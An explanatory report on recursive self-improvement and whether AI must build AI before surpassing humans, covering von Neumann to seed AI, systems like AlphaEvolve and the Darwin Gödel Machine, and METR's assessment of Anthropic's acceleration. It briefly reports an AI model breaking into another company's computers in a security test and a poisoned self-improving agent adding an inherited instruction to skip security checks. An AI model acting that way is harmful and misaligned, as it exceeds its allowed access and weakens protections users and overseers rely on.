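# Must AI be able to build AI on its own before it can surpass or replace humans?

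## The claim and its origins

Debates about the future of artificial intelligence include many versions of the claim that AI will not surpass or replace humanity until it can generate new AI without people. In autonomous AI generation, an AI system produces a new AI system at least as capable as itself, and no person makes the essential decisions. Copying a file does not count as generation. In a related idea, recursive self-improvement, each AI system helps produce a better one, which is then better at producing the next.

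Some people find the claim comforting. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". A singularity is a period of accelerating technological change that breaks with earlier history. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in response that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends, so the OpenAI model that had just broken into another company's computers during a security test learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of specialist chips and an enormous amount of energy. Riemer and Peter grant that models already help, for instance by generating training data, but say that people always start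 the process.

The point about fixed numbers is true but matters less than it seems to, because a model could produce a more capable one without altering itself, by writing the code and data to train it. The reassurance depends mainly on the other point, that people start and steer the process. That could change even if no model ever learns while in use.

Other people see the same link between AI that builds AI and AI that outdoes people, and find it alarming. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports a forecast that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made in November 2026. Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and, as a result, be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or sooner. Salvaggio doubts this. He points out that many AI agents working together are usually instances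 of one trained model, and that a closed loop without fresh variety may produce feedback, like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring the outcome about. The comfort depends on the ability to build AI alone being necessary for AI to surpass or replace humans, while the alarm depends on that ability being sufficient.

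A loaf of bread needs heat and flour in different ways. Heat is necessary as a cause, because dough left on a cold counter stays dough, but it is not sufficient, because a hot oven with nothing in it produces no bread. Flour is necessary by definition. It is part of what people mean by "loaf", so nobody has to run an experiment to find out whether a loaf needs it. The oven, which most people would name first, is only the usual method, and cooks across China steam their bread in a pot instead.

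The claim that opened this section says that building AI is a necessary condition for AI to surpass people. If it is true, and if AI cannot yet build AI, then AI cannot yet surpass people, which may reassure Riemer and Peter's readers until AI can build AI. But it does not follow that AI will surpass people once it meets that condition. Patel's forecast depends on this second step, so it requires the condition to be close to sufficient. Automated research would have to carry AI past human experts in every field within a few years, using the chips and electricity that exist by then.

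Someone can believe that AI must be able to build AI on its own before it can surpass humans without believing that this ability would be enough, and vice versa. An engineer may expect human researchers to reach superhuman AI through ordinary hard work, but still think that automated research would get there sooner. Others may think that nothing will surpass people until AI can build AI, but expect a shortage of chips to prevent runaway growth even then. Much of the dispute is about whether every route to superhuman AI requires AI that can build AI, or whether that is just the route people think of first.

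### How developers build a frontier model

"AI building AI" covers the several kinds of work involved in developing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and AI could take over some of them long before others.

1. Researchers choose what to try: a change to the structure of the network, a new training method, a different mixture of data. Most ideas fail, and nobody can afford to test them all, so a good deal depends on judgment about which ones deserve the effort.

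2. Engineers write the code. It defines the network, spreads the training across thousands of chips, and keeps the run going when some of the chips break.

3. Data teams gather text, program code, images and other material, strip out duplicates and junk, commission examples from human experts, and have existing models generate more.

4. Before committing to a large run, the developer trains small models to compare ideas and extrapolates from the results. A full-sized run costs too much to serve as a trial.

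5. Pretraining comes next. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. It processes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, its error on that token is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it a 1% chance scores 4.6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, over and over, to bring the average error down across trillions of tokens.

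6. In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, a scoring method grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the patterns behind the successful ones more likely. Salvaggio describes the variant that he thinks explains many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer automatically.

7. Evaluators test the finished model for ability, reliability and dangerous skills. Managers then decide whether to release it, train it further or drop it, and what they learn shapes the next round of ideas.

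All of this work requires chips and power. Firms design specialised processors, a small number of factories manufacture them, construction crews build data centres, and utilities connect these to the grid. People in the field call the resulting hardware and processing compute. A model that could do all seven kinds of work above would still depend on this physical base, unless machines ran that as well. Whether such a model would count as building AI "on its own" is partly a matter of definition.

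Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every loop of self-improvement as a bet that some signal can stand in for human judgment. Such a signal is easy to get for code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A signal for choosing research ideas is much harder to find, because it may not be clear whether a line of research was worth three months until long after those months are over, and passing many tests does not settle the question.

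### From von Neumann to "seed AI"

The idea that machines must cross a threshold before they can produce better machines is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the modern computer, introduced it in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of course notes from Binghamton University, relates the lectures to biology. He began with two observations that seem equally obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. Machines appear to produce things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that can build another must seemingly contain a full description of the other plus the instructions for assembling it, so complexity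 should decrease at every step.

His solution was to propose a critical level of complexity. An automaton below this level can only build automata simpler than itself, while one above it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive". By complexity he mainly meant what a machine can do, and he used the number of its parts only as a crude measure of this. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts for a machine built from a dozen or two simple kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. The ENIAC, the largest computer of the day, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

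In von Neumann's design, a tape φ(*X*) describes a machine *X*. A builder, *A*, reads the tape and assembles *X* from loose parts. A second device, *B*, copies the tape. A controller, *C*, runs the two in turn and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the assembly *A + B + C* has the tape φ(*A + B + C*), it reproduces itself, making another *A + B + C* with the same tape inside. If the tape is instead φ(*A + B + C + D*), where *D* is some further piece of machinery, the offspring has a part that its parent lacked. Salzberg and Sayama credit von Neumann with proving that artificial automata can in principle grow more complex in the way organisms do.

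Von Neumann's proof is about construction, though, while the modern claim is mostly about design. Something has to put *D* on the tape. In nature, mutation and selection do this, slowly and with much waste. Von Neumann's automaton builds what the tape describes but has no way to find a better description. Of the seven kinds of work above, he showed that a machine could do the assembly, but he left open where the ideas would come from.

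Research on self-reproducing machines offers a warning against assuming that a sufficient ability is also necessary. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine was a universal constructor, one that can build any machine from its description. Langton, in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, concludes that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but not necessary, and presents a much simpler structure that copies itself by passing its description around a loop. His result depends partly on a definition, because he slightly loosened the criteria for "genuine" self-reproduction.

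In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, linked the idea of machines building machines to human intelligence. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. So in Good's account, the machine already surpasses humans when it starts to design its successors.

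Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity" past which nobody could see (reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks together with their users might do so, people might become so closely joined to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

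Riemer and Peter credit Vinge with a definition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself. His own account is less clear-cut. Two of his four routes to greater-than-human intelligence involve enhancing humans, and he expects "still more intelligent entities" to follow once such intelligence drives progress. He calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", but a few pages later he says the same of the "intellectual runaway". He also imagines that the singularity might fail to arrive because people cannot automate hardware design and progress in hardware levels off. Readers can therefore find support in Vinge both for the view that AI must design AI first and for the view that it need not.

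Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the closest to the claim. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and, as Salvaggio notes, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", proposed a "seed AI", a system that people build only up to the point where it can improve itself, after which each version produces a more capable one. Unlike Good's machine, which has to be brilliant at everything from the start, a seed AI can begin well below human level in most respects, as long as it is good at improving AI. In this scenario, AI gains the ability to build AI before it surpasses people. But even if this route to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work) would work, it would take a further argument to show that there is no other.

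These ideas have since become separate definitions of the singularity in ordinary usage. A reader wrote to The Japan Times (2015) to correct a columnist who had described the singularity as the moment when machines become smarter than people. The reader insisted that it is the moment when machines gain the ability to design improvements to themselves, and that robots in the workforce are "a completely separate issue". If so, a singularity requires self-improving AI by definition, but this doesn't establish what must happen before machines can surpass people. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* criticizes the inconsistent use of the phrase and sides with the columnist, saying that the singularity is triggered by the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans.

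The question of jobs can be separated from the rest of the claim, as the letter suggests. Noriko Arai is a mathematical logician who led a project to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exams. Her Japanese bestseller, *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks* (2018), has a chapter called "Singularity is Science Fiction", but it also has a section headed "AI Will Take Our Jobs" and ends with the prospect of an "AI Great Depression". Arai evidently thought AI could displace a great many workers without a singularity.

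This report therefore has to test separately whether AI must be able to generate AI on its own before it can surpass people, before a singularity can begin, and before it can replace people, either in their jobs or altogether.

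## What counts as AI generating AI on its own

Whether an AI is generating AI on its own depends on *scope*, which is how much of the new system the AI produces, and *human direction*, which is how much people still decide. Autonomous AI generation requires very little human direction and a scope wide enough to cover a complete successor, meaning the next AI system that a development process produces. A program that writes ten thousand lines of training code to an engineer's specification is building AI in a sense, but it has too much human direction to qualify, while one that runs unattended for a month and adjusts one setting has too narrow a scope.

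Many discussions mention only one of the two scales. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more careful. They point out that evidence of AI assisting research does not show that the assistance reinforces itself, still less that research can run without people. They add that anyone making the stronger claim should specify how much humans are involved and where.

### From self-play to a complete successor

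When the scope is narrow, a program improves within a framework that people built. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, from the rules alone. For each position, its neural network gave every legal move a probability and estimated who would win. A search procedure used these to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero played itself repeatedly, while the training algorithm adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its win estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then made the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best programs of the day, after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips.

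AlphaZero's training was a loop in which each version generated the training data for a better one. But people designed the network, the search algorithm and the training rule, and AlphaZero could not change any of them.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system as *h* = 𝒜(*B*, *E*). *E* is experience, and *h* is the policy the system learns, its rule for choosing what to do. *B* is the inductive bias, the built-in preferences that determine which policy the system adopts when several fit the experience equally well. Another function, *U*, updates *B*. Under the paper's definition of recursive self-improvement, a system must improve *B* on its own and also revise *U*. AlphaZero does not meet this definition because it changes *h* but not *B* or *U*.

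Automated search for network designs gets as far as *B*, because a network's structure is one of its built-in preferences. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, trained one neural network to propose designs for others. It wrote each design as a string of choices, such as the size of a filter or which layers to connect. Zoph and Le trained and tested each design on a standard collection of small photographs, and used its accuracy to reward the proposing network. The best of 12,800 designs was about as accurate as the best human designs. However, Zoph and Le had still decided which options the network could choose from. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy under which this is "weak" self-improvement, because the system optimises within a fixed framework and must run into diminishing returns. In "strong"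 self-improvement, the system would improve its ability to improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It is a coding agent, a language model plus software that lets it run programs and edit files. That software is called the harness, and this agent rewrites its own. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and the Tokyo company Sakana AI published it in 2025. In each round, according to IBTimes UK's *The Takeoff Has Started*, the agent takes a programming test, reviews its results, proposes and makes one change to its own Python code meant to raise the score, and takes the test again. Working versions go into an archive, including some that score worse, because a poor version may lead to a good one. The score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%, according to *Beyond Superintelligence*.

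The Darwin Gödel Machine takes half its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. The newer system requires no proof and keeps versions that test well. There is some case for calling this strong self-improvement, since an agent that programs better should also reprogram itself better. However, the language model, the archive, the test and the rule for picking which version to modify next all stayed the same.

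A later system, Hyperagents, also lets an agent edit its own improvement procedure. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted bad tasks in the system's tests. The agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its descendants inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests. So later agents in these systems do inherit changes, including unwanted ones.

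Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, works on algorithms used in training the underlying model. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the part that can be changed, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs each candidate and scores it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the best-scoring candidates become the starting points for more edits. AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which Google DeepMind said cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training, but a 1% saving is a small part of producing a new model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the objectives, the infrastructure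 and the evaluation all came from outside the system.

Running a whole research programme is a much bigger step, because someone has to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an approach. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes a project in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its agents the unsolved safety problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total and came close to solving it, though people had chosen the problem. Salvaggio reports a less successful experiment, in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed.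 The results may differ because an agent can keep checking how well a weak supervisor is doing, while progress on many research questions is harder to check.

*RSI Arena* (2026) comes closer to a complete successor. Ten agents each had 144 hours to further train the same base model, which had only been pretrained. Evaluators tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks, and members of the public compared the models' answers. Each agent then trained its own model further, using the record of those comparisons. Three of the models gave more harmful help than the base model, and safety had not been part of the task. The agents did a large share of the work that follows pretraining, but not the pretraining itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the complete version, an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet."

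The broadest definition would require AI to produce its successor's chips and power too. AI already contributes a little to this. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposed a simplification to a circuit in one of Google's chips. But von Neumann let his automaton assemble its offspring from ready-made parts, and the definition of autonomous AI generation should allow the same. OpenAI's researchers can build AI even though the company buys its chips and electricity. Whether machines could keep themselves running without people is a separate question.

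### What people still decide

In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere released "The Last AI Built by Humans", a paper that grades systems mainly by human direction. It had not been through peer review, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* points out. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* outlines the progression:

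1. The AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It works out what new information or experience it needs.
4. It keeps adapting after release.
5. It persistently refines the methods for improving AI.

The paper also requires improvements to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify. A system's stage indicates little about the range of tasks its successors can do. For example, a system could keep refining its own methods indefinitely but produce only better chess-playing systems. A high stage also doesn't guarantee good results. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a scheme with the same five kinds of control and recommends recording the quality of successors separately.

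People may still decide what counts as "better" long after they have handed over the rest of the work. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% of them measure success against something a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective. Salvaggio quotes a remark about signals standing in for human judgment from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). If a person wrote the tests, that person's judgment affects every round, even if nobody looks at the system for weeks, so how long a system runs unsupervised is a poor measure of how much people direct it.

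A researcher who spoke to Der Spiegel (2026) sets a much stricter standard. He says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break the job into smaller tasks by itself. With today's models, he says, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

People may also make decisions that don't require them. A laboratory might insist that a manager sign off every training run, even if the manager has nothing to add. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "operational closure" for a property of the whole development process, as distinct from the autonomy of the model. A laboratory with a brilliant AI and a slow approval committee would have low closure, which matters a great deal for how fast AI improves. But the claim that AI cannot surpass people until it *can* generate AI is about ability,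 and the better test of ability is to imagine that the people leave. The AI already had the ability if work stops only because a form needs a signature, but people were making the essential decisions if work stops because no remaining system can tell a promising idea from a bad one.

### Definitions in use

Companies that talk about recursive self-improvement have very different standards for what counts. Anthropic uses the term for a fully autonomous AI that develops its own successor. OpenAI's stated goal, as *RSI Arena* reports it, is an automated AI researcher by 2028, which leaves open who would direct its work. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists using AI tools to develop better AI were already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", although IBTimes UK quotes him conceding that this is not the same as an AI updating its own code completely autonomously. Sakana AI's *The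 Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announces a laboratory for redesigning the development process with AI. Recursive self-improvement could therefore already be under way by Altman's usage but still be years off by Anthropic's.

Academic usage varies just as much. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which then does the same. Pu and colleagues say that human approval may remain part of the process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI help with its own research and development, with each improved system helping further, and treats full autonomy as the case most likely to produce an explosive rise in ability. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), people who work on software agents now use the term for loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the model stays unchanged.

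Yang's (2026) Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, compares the AI with its human creators. It identifies three ways in which those creators limit today's models: the models learn inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text, they depend on a finite stock of human data, and their training uses only the algorithms that human researchers find. The aim is an AI that can improve itself better than its creators can. Such an AI has already surpassed people at AI research, so this definition makes at least some superhuman ability part of self-improvement. The definition of autonomous AI generation avoids this by comparing the new system with the AI that made it. A mediocre AI that could produce an equally mediocre one without help would meet that definition.

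In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines a natural being as one that has evolved and develops, and an artificial being as one that a natural being created. He then extends the idea to artificial beings that other artificial beings create, so that a long enough line of them would be artificial to the *n*th degree. Counting generations works when each system has one maker, but it gives no clear answer for a model that 2,000 engineers and many coding agents built together, which is now the usual case.

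In 2019, Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn to produce general AI by themselves, whereas most AI researchers try to invent the pieces of intelligence one at a time and hope to assemble them later. He said such an algorithm would have to discover network structures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which to learn. His main reason for thinking this possible is that evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. An algorithm could in principle do the same, though it would need an enormous amount of compute. People might decide very little after starting it, but this isn't autonomous AI generation under the definition used here, because the generator is a search process and not an AI system. Anyone who says that only an AI able to build AI could lead to superhuman AI has to explain why this route would fail.

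### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and argues that where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they can say about its abilities. He is right that the boundary matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself if the self is the whole agent, including its harness, but not if the self is only the model's weights, which stayed the same throughout. If the self is a whole company, with its staff, chips and models, then AI companies have been improving themselves for years, as has every other successful business.

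*RSI Arena* fits poorly with a strict reading, in which an AI must improve itself, because its agents spent their 144 hours working on a base model that somebody else had made. If one of them had produced a model better than itself, it would not have improved itself, but an AI would have produced a more capable AI, which for most purposes is what people hope for or fear. *From AGI to ASI* says in a footnote that it uses "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that the process need not be one AI rewriting itself. It can be spread across agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

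Salvaggio's question still has some force without the word "self", because he also doubts that a model can produce equally good signals for every part of its own development. A model may be excellent at judging whether code runs but poor at judging which data to gather. Where the boundary is then matters little, because something inside it has to supply the missing judgment, and at present that is usually a person.

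### Hard cases

**Copying its own weights.** Copying does not count as generation because it involves no design. An AI that copies its weights to another computer has literally produced a system at least as capable as itself, but the copy contains the same numbers, and making it takes no more understanding than copying a photograph. In von Neumann's terms, the tape has been copied but nobody has added *D*. Copying can still be important. *From AGI to ASI* lists the division of labour among many agents as one of the ways AI could improve, and a thousand copies with well-chosen roles may do what a single copy cannot. If an AI worked out those roles itself, it would have designed something new, but that would be an organisation, which is more like the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewritten harness than a new model.

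**Distilling a smaller model.** In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Pretraining uses only the token that came next in the text, while distillation can use the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, the error is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student's weights are new, so distillation is more than copying, but it usually fails the other conditions because the student ends up somewhat weaker and engineers, rather than the teacher, choose its size, data and training schedule. If an AI made those choices and the student matched that AI, the case would only just count. Yang's thesis includes a more interesting related method, in which a model generates synthetic data from a fixed stock of text and uses it to improve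 its own pretraining, with no ready-made teacher to imitate.

An AI can write most of the code for its successor while people still design that successor. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of its code, but according to Der Spiegel, the developers have to check the code line by line. The percentage doesn't show how much of the work of building Claude that Claude does, since one line that changes the learning rule can matter more than thousands that move files around. It also doesn't measure how much people direct the work.

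An AI builds its successor on its own if it chooses the ideas, writes the code, gathers the data, runs the training and judges the result, while people only approve or reject the budget. Those people have real power because they decide whether the successor will exist, but they don't decide what it will be like. Similarly, when a drug company's board funds a laboratory, the chemists still get the credit for the molecule. The AI would no longer be building its successor on its own if the people approving the budget read five proposals for the next model and picked the one they thought would work best, because the successor would then depend on their judgment about AI.

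## How much of AI development AI does today

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of how much AI contributes to building AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model without them.

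METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, records of which employees were behind which advances, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, though they give it free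 use of their models.

### How METR measured the speed-up

To compare the pace of progress in 2024 with the pace in 2026, METR needed a measure of ability that works for models from both years. A single test won't do, because models outgrow it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, solves this by combining many tests. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it relies on item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In the standard form of the theory, a model with ability θ taking a test of difficulty *b* has an expected score of

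1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose *a* is 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, a model two points better should score 88%, and a model four points better should score 98%. The first two-point gain is obvious from the test results, but the second is easy to miss, and a further one would be almost invisible. The method therefore estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, from whatever scores exist, so that hard tests can take over where easy ones stop being informative. No model has to sit them all.

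Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later one, then divides the second slope by the first. Using October 2025 as the dividing point, METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation assumes that a point gained near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point gained lower down.

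The ratio also depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast its models were already improving, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is less reliable than 1.9.

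Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The company's own technical document for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives three of their codenames, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Model 4 finished training in September or October. thezvi concedes that, based on the released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

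METR's own overall range, about 1.3 to 3, is wider than the confidence interval because the interval allows for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, stress METR's distinction between "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and "messy" ones, which are harder to define. AECI consists mostly of well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before on those tasks but only slightly faster on messy ones, the index would still show a doubling. METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. For example, some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, and AECI has sometimes lagged behind improvements in what models can do in practice.

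METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out and because progress in AI had depended so heavily on ever more compute. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. Still, the doubling is the judgment of most of METR's team, not all of it.

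### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company could improve its models faster for many reasons besides AI, such as more chips, more staff or a run of good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute was already growing at the same rate before October 2025, so that growth can't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would be supplying about 0.8 of the extra year.

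AI's share of the acceleration seems to have grown over time. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Benjamin Todd looked at the arithmetic after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and his conclusion in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* fits with METR's view. He found that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain so large an improvement. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

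Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

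The second reason holds even if every answer was accurate. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest no faster. The whole job then goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. If AI speeds up half of the work 12 times, and the other half is work like waiting for a training run to finish, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the overall speed would only double. So the 12 in the polls and the 1.9 on the index could both be right. However, METR did not base its estimate on this formula, and real companies can rearrange their work to do more of the tasks AI has sped up.

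There is also good reason to doubt the answers' accuracy. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools in the spring, it warned that people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions, though it still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence. Todd mentions an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. How a company asks matters too. After Anthropic reported that staff credited Mythos Preview with a fourfold productivity boost, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question had been and how long staff had spent answering it. "Four times as productive" might mean finishing the same work in a quarter of the time, or producing four times as much, including things that nobody would have bothered with before.

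### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, as thezvi points out, the analysis of what might slow progress. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

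Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. His argument is reasonable, since instructions for speeding up AI research would help the developers whom safety researchers want to slow down. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons to withhold the material, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it would really have helped other developers.

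Anthropic's statements about its own speed a few months earlier give some reason to want outside checks. In its public risk report of August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it more likely too high than too low, but also saying that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.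 METR also judged that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

If the estimate really was 1.97, the August wording was not false, and METR and Anthropic roughly agree on the size of the effect. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be, because both worked from the same internal data.

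### Help from AI and work by AI

None of these figures measures autonomy. A laboratory could double its speed with better software tools and no AI, or with AI that only answered its engineers' questions. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly through assistance, not fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

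Anthropic has sometimes asked its staff whether a model could replace a researcher outright. Todd describes a survey of 18 researchers in which one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody had given either answer about the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that even these few researchers would have lowered their answers after some discussion.

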